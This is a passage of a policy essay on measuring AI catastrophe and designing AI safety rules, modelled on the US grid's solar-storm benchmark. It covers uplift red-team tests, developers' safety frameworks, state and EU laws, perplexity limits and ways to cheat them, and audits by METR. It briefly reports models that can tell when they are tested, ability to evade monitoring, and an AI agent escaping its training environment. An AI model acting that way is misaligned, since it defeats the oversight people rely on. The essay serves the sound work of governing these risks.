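A more basic objection is that there is no common unit for a death, a stolen fortune and a rigged election. Sidhu and colleagues offer a partial reply. They argue that conflicting definitions of an incident cause trouble because legal duties depend on them, but that several classification systems can coexist if each answers a different question. One system might record why a failure happened and another whom it hurt. An incident would then be described in several ways instead of given a single grade, and nobody would have to decide how many dollars equal a life. Officials with limited money would still have to choose which harms to tackle first, but they could make that choice openly instead of leaving it to whoever set the thresholds.

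Even within one kind of harm, the levels are ordinal, so they rank incidents without showing how far apart they are. On the Delphi study's physical scale, the minimum number of casualties rises about a hundredfold from level 3 to level 4 and about ten-thousandfold from level 4 to level 5. Averaging the ratings treats these two steps as equal. In the survey, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe about five percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities.

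More sophisticated statistics can mislead too. Giudici and colleagues summarised the MIT ratings in two ways that don't treat the levels as ordinary numbers. The first measured how far the ratings for each kind of harm leaned towards the top of the scale, and it put malicious content first and environmental harm last. The second measured how unevenly the ratings were spread across the levels, and it almost exactly reversed the order. Environmental harm came first because nearly every incident had the same low rating for it. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score on the second measure does not mean greater severity, but still suggest that it could help identify priorities. A count of incidents at each level would be harder to misread.

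## Could AI rules be built around a benchmark event?

The American grid standard describes one extreme solar storm, and each utility has to show that its system would survive it, so utilities do not have to agree on when the next such storm will come. A regulator could treat AI the same way, by specifying a disaster of fixed severity and requiring every developer to show that its safeguards would prevent it. People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and people who put it at 0.1% might still agree on which attacks those safeguards should withstand. No AI law or published proposal appears to take quite this form, but a hypothetical example can show where such a rule would lack evidence.

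### One benchmark, step by step

Suppose the regulator chooses a cyberattack as the benchmark event. Five people with ordinary programming skills have three months and access to a developer's model. They try to break into a power company's computers and cut off electricity to a million people for three days.

| Step | Power grid | AI model | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A 100-year storm with a field of 8 V/km | The attack on the power company | How often people would attempt it |
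| Local scaling | Factors for latitude and rock | Factors for who can use the model, and with what tools | The size of any of these factors |
| Test | Computer simulation of the grid | Teams attack a copy of the company's network, with and without the model | How well the results predict real attacks |
| Threshold | No voltage collapse; a heating study at 75 amperes | A maximum rise in the teams' success rate | How large a rise is tolerable |
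| Corrective plan | A plan within a year, then two to four years for repairs | Restricted access at once, then better safeguards | How long the new safeguards would hold |

NERC could calculate its scenario from 21 years of magnetic readings, but an AI regulator would have to choose one by judgement and would have no basis for calling it a once-in-100-years attack. It would also need several scenarios, because a model that is useless to hackers might still help someone grow a pathogen.

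The scaling step is harder. A model's effect depends on how many people try to misuse it as well as on how much it helps each of them:

extra successful attacks per year = N × (p₁ − p₀)

Here N is the number of groups that try each year, p₀ is their chance of success without the model, and p₁ is their chance with it. If the model raises the chance from 1% to 3% and 50 groups try, it causes one extra successful attack a year. If only five groups try, it causes one a decade. A model that anyone can use would presumably attract more attempts than one restricted to vetted companies, so the regulator would need scaling factors for N. Critics complained that NERC had based its latitude factors on only 12 storms, and an AI regulator would have no past cases to base its factors on.

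Assessors already have a design for the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a version for biological weapons in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model and some without, and assessors compare their success rates. But the test needs many people to give a clear result. Suppose four of 20 teams succeed with the model and two of 20 succeed without it. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, from 10% to 20%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +32 percentage points, so the model might have made no difference or even lowered the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the regulator would need about 200 teams in each group, or 2,000 people working for three months. To detect a rise from 1% to 3%, it would need nearly 800 teams in each group. AI agents could replace the human teams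 at far lower cost, but they would represent a different kind of attacker.

Developers could also prepare for the test in a way that utilities cannot, by training a model to refuse exactly the requests that the test contains. Knowing the scenario does not by itself make a power grid stronger. The regulator could publish the severity of the attack but keep the details secret and change them each time, though this would not help against a model that can tell when it is being tested.

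The pass mark for a power grid depends partly on physics, because the grid's voltage either collapses or it doesn't. For AI, someone has to decide how many extra attacks society will accept in return for a useful model. Utilities rejected a threshold of 15 amperes and then approved one of 75, and AI developers would have strong reason to press for a similar change.

Repairs could be much faster for AI than for power grids. A utility may take four years to install new hardware, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict access the same day. A developer cannot recall copies of a model whose files it has published, so that kind of model would have to pass the benchmark test before release.

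The regulator could carry out the first and last of the five steps today. It could also run the test without a pass mark, publish the results, and set the pass mark once it had enough results to see how models differ. FERC did something similar when it approved an imperfect standard and ordered utilities to hand over their storm measurements.

### What developers have promised

The nearest existing rules are the if-then commitments in developers' safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's example of a trigger is a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a biological or nuclear weapon. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares three companies' versions: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk categories, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. All three companies promise to hold back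 a model that lacks the required safeguards, and they name the people who decide.

A benchmark event would add something that an if-then commitment lacks, which is a standard for what safeguards must withstand as well as when they are due. Without that standard, two companies could both promise "strong protection against misuse" at the same capability, yet one model might resist the five attackers for three months while the other failed in an afternoon.

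The developer also sets the threshold and can move it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions may well be improvements, since early thresholds were often vague, but a utility could not rewrite its benchmark alone. Even when a threshold is fixed, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it, and under a voluntary commitment the company decides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

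Some commitments also depend on what competitors do. According to Mengesha, Anthropic has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is understandable, because one cautious company can do little good if an equally dangerous model is already on sale. But it also makes the commitment weakest under intense competition.

Mengesha also points out that the frameworks treat each hazard separately. They have no trigger for a cyberattack that disables the safety controls of a biological laboratory, or for a model that copies itself out of the developer's computers but cannot improve itself. Rules built around a single benchmark event would have the same weakness.

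### What California, New York and the EU require

Legislators have turned some of these promises into duties.

| Rule | Status | Harm it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents |
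| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Largely follows California's definition | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | "Systemic risk", with no number attached | Assess risks, sort them into tiers, justify which tiers are acceptable |

SB 53 comes closest to describing a scenario. It covers only disasters in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The law therefore specifies a kind of event and a size, which is about half of a benchmark, but it does not require developers to show that their models would not cause such an event. A company that breaks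 the promises in its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but a company can reduce its exposure to these fines by promising less.

New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. This was a performance requirement, although it left courts to interpret "unreasonable". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

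The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU's market, public health, safety, rights or society, and can spread at scale. Companies that sign the code must examine at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They set their own risk tiers and give their own reasons for accepting a risk. The European Commission can challenge those reasons, and the Act set August 2026 as the date it could start imposing fines.

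These rules define catastrophe differently from one another and from researchers. An accident that seriously injured 60 people would be catastrophic under California's rules but only "substantial" on the Delphi survey's scale. The lower threshold makes sense for a reporting duty, since officials want to hear about incidents well short of the worst case. It would make a poor benchmark event, because safeguards that stop a small attack may fail against a large one.

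### Could one number set a limit?

OpenAI has suggested a different kind of rule, which would limit how capable models become instead of testing what their safeguards withstand. Storm planners have no equivalent, because nobody can limit the Sun's activity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure. The essay, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, includes figures the company would normally hide from competitors.

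Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers begin by training a model on a huge collection of writing, a stage called pretraining, in which it learns to guess each next word or piece of a word. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n pieces that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity is better. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to go below a set perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

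On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. They say OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment, and that the pause set the company back against its competitors. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that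 broke it.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over many benchmarks. Models now answer nearly everything on those benchmarks correctly, while perplexity has stayed useful, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Perplexity has a lower limit, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows what that limit is.

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the exchange of data and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but objects that perplexity ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples, which use a combined score for general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and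 o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although GPT-4.5 was less capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat very easily. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be to train a model to put half of its probability on meaningless characters. This would halve the probability of every correct piece of text and so double the perplexity. Telling the model to ignore those characters would restore the original model.

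Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch the obvious tricks by reading the training code and data and briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure that auditors could always tell cheating from an honest change of method. For example, a developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several words at once.

A limit might also change what developers work on. Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods without using them, so models could improve very suddenly if the limit loosened or a company broke it. They also find it plausible that reinforcement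 learning could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the limit would come too late.

They support the proposal anyway, because companies have no common standard now and could improve a flawed one later. FERC approved the first grid standard for a similar reason. But the comparison only partly supports their case, because FERC could order NERC to fix the benchmark, and OpenAI's proposal gives nobody that power.

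Even if a company reported a model's perplexity honestly, a regulator could not tell from it which particular dangers the model posed. Pachocki lists this among four weaknesses of the idea, since a given perplexity does not correspond to any test result a company could act on. Grid operators have a similar problem with the Kp index, which describes the whole planet and gives them little information about any one transformer. The two kinds of rule might work better together. A regulator could use perplexity, along with a measure of ability after reinforcement learning, to decide which models need testing, and a scenario like the attack on the power company to decide which of them pass.

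Kaplan would track three other things: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a way to measure that speedup, using the share of the company's research that AI performs. It also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Only developers have the data for these measures, so someone outside the company would need to check each one.

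### Who should write the rules?

The case for letting AI developers draft their own standard is the same as it was for utilities, which is that they know the equipment. The grid standard became much stronger because FERC could send drafts back. The main American agreement on AI, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no such step. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

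The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by then to review compliance.

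This is very fast compared with grid regulation. The first deadlines fall three months after the signing, while FERC gave NERC 18 months just to propose a planning standard. But the companies set the minimum standards themselves, no agency has to approve them, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. NERC's first draft also left out repair deadlines, and utilities face them only because FERC insisted. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, which would give officials a chance to add a deadline for the audits.

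Other proposals would put a private body between the companies and the government. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark suggested in 2023 that governments should set the results they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require each developer to hire one. Competition would push these regulators to find cheaper and better tests. It could also push them to be lenient, because developers would choose who regulated them. The government would therefore have to be willing to revoke regulators' licences.

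As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 took a related approach. The state's attorney general would have approved expert organisations to certify models, and developers with a certificate would have had some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. That protection would have given companies a reason to take part, but it would also have weakened one of the few pressures on them to do more than the certificate required. FERC refused to grant that kind of protection for complying with the grid standard.

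Others want governments to take the lead. Resources argues that legislators should write the rules with the industry's help, and that executives, however well-intentioned, should not decide whether and how to release technology that could upend modern life. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) goes much further. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by default. They consider light regulation of private companies extremely unsafe, and they want governments to build an "off switch" (the legal and technical means to halt advanced AI development everywhere) and eventually to use it.

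If Barnett and Scher are right, a benchmark event might do harm by making an uncontrollable model look safe, because the model could pass every scenario officials had thought of. Their own plan needs an international agreement, which they admit would be difficult. A benchmark could still be used alongside a halt, because somebody would have to decide when to use the off switch, and a failed benchmark would be better grounds for that decision than a general sense of alarm.

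Of these arrangements, letting the industry do the drafting under a strong regulator looks the most workable for a benchmark event, as long as the regulator has its own technical staff and a legal right to see test results before the first draft. Without that staff and access, the regulator could seldom correct the industry's numbers, as FERC found.

### Who should check them?

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence so far of what outside checks can do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report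 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

That distinction matters for any benchmark. A power grid that passes its test in 2026 will probably pass in 2027, because the rock beneath it and its wires will be much the same. But if an AI model is safe only because it is weak, its safety is almost no evidence that its successor will be safe.

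The October review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and could not test the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or stop its publication. To its credit, Anthropic removed nothing and the conclusions did not change, but readers had to depend on its goodwill. In November, METR had far more access, and Anthropic did remove evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A list like that is a sensible minimum for any audit because it shows readers where the gaps are.

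Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies and acknowledges strong social ties between its staff and theirs. Gyges says the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has over it. The October review weakens the complaint about independence, because a captured auditor would be unlikely to call its client's evidence inadequate. The complaint about authority is much harder to answer, because METR can disagree publicly but cannot delay a model.

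Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors have government backing, which Amodei seems to want for evaluators too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists embedded evaluators and compulsory testing and auditing among Amodei's five principles for AI legislation.

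The Accord will soon create a market for auditors, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but the question is fair. Without a common scenario and pass mark, six auditors could approve six companies against six different standards. A benchmark event would help even without legal force, because it would give all the auditors the same scenario to assess companies against.

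### Making the plans fit together

A benchmark tests one developer at a time, but a real attack would involve several organisations at once. In the invented example, the developer might see suspicious requests, a cloud company might host the attackers' software, and the power company would see its screens go dark. Mengesha argues that current safety policies concentrate on preventing such an event and hardly consider how these organisations would respond together. Each company waits for the others to fund a joint response because everyone benefits a little, whoever pays.

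Uncertainty makes the waiting worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When nobody knew exactly how much would be enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate, because they had no reason to expect the others to pay.

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans for gaps. If the power company's plan relied on the developer to shut off the attackers' access, and the developer's plan was to wait for a court order, officials would find out before the attack. Companies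 with good plans might get lighter regulation or better access to government contracts. They might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger in their plan occurred.

Nobody has tried this for AI, and companies would probably resist it. Mengesha acknowledges that a vague plan leaves a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors, and that a trigger set too low would produce false alarms until people stopped taking it seriously. The bond could make the first problem worse, since the safest way to avoid losing it is to file a trigger that will hardly ever occur. The panel could counter this by writing the trigger into the scenario, as the grid standard does with its storm. Companies could then choose how to respond, but not which event requires a response.
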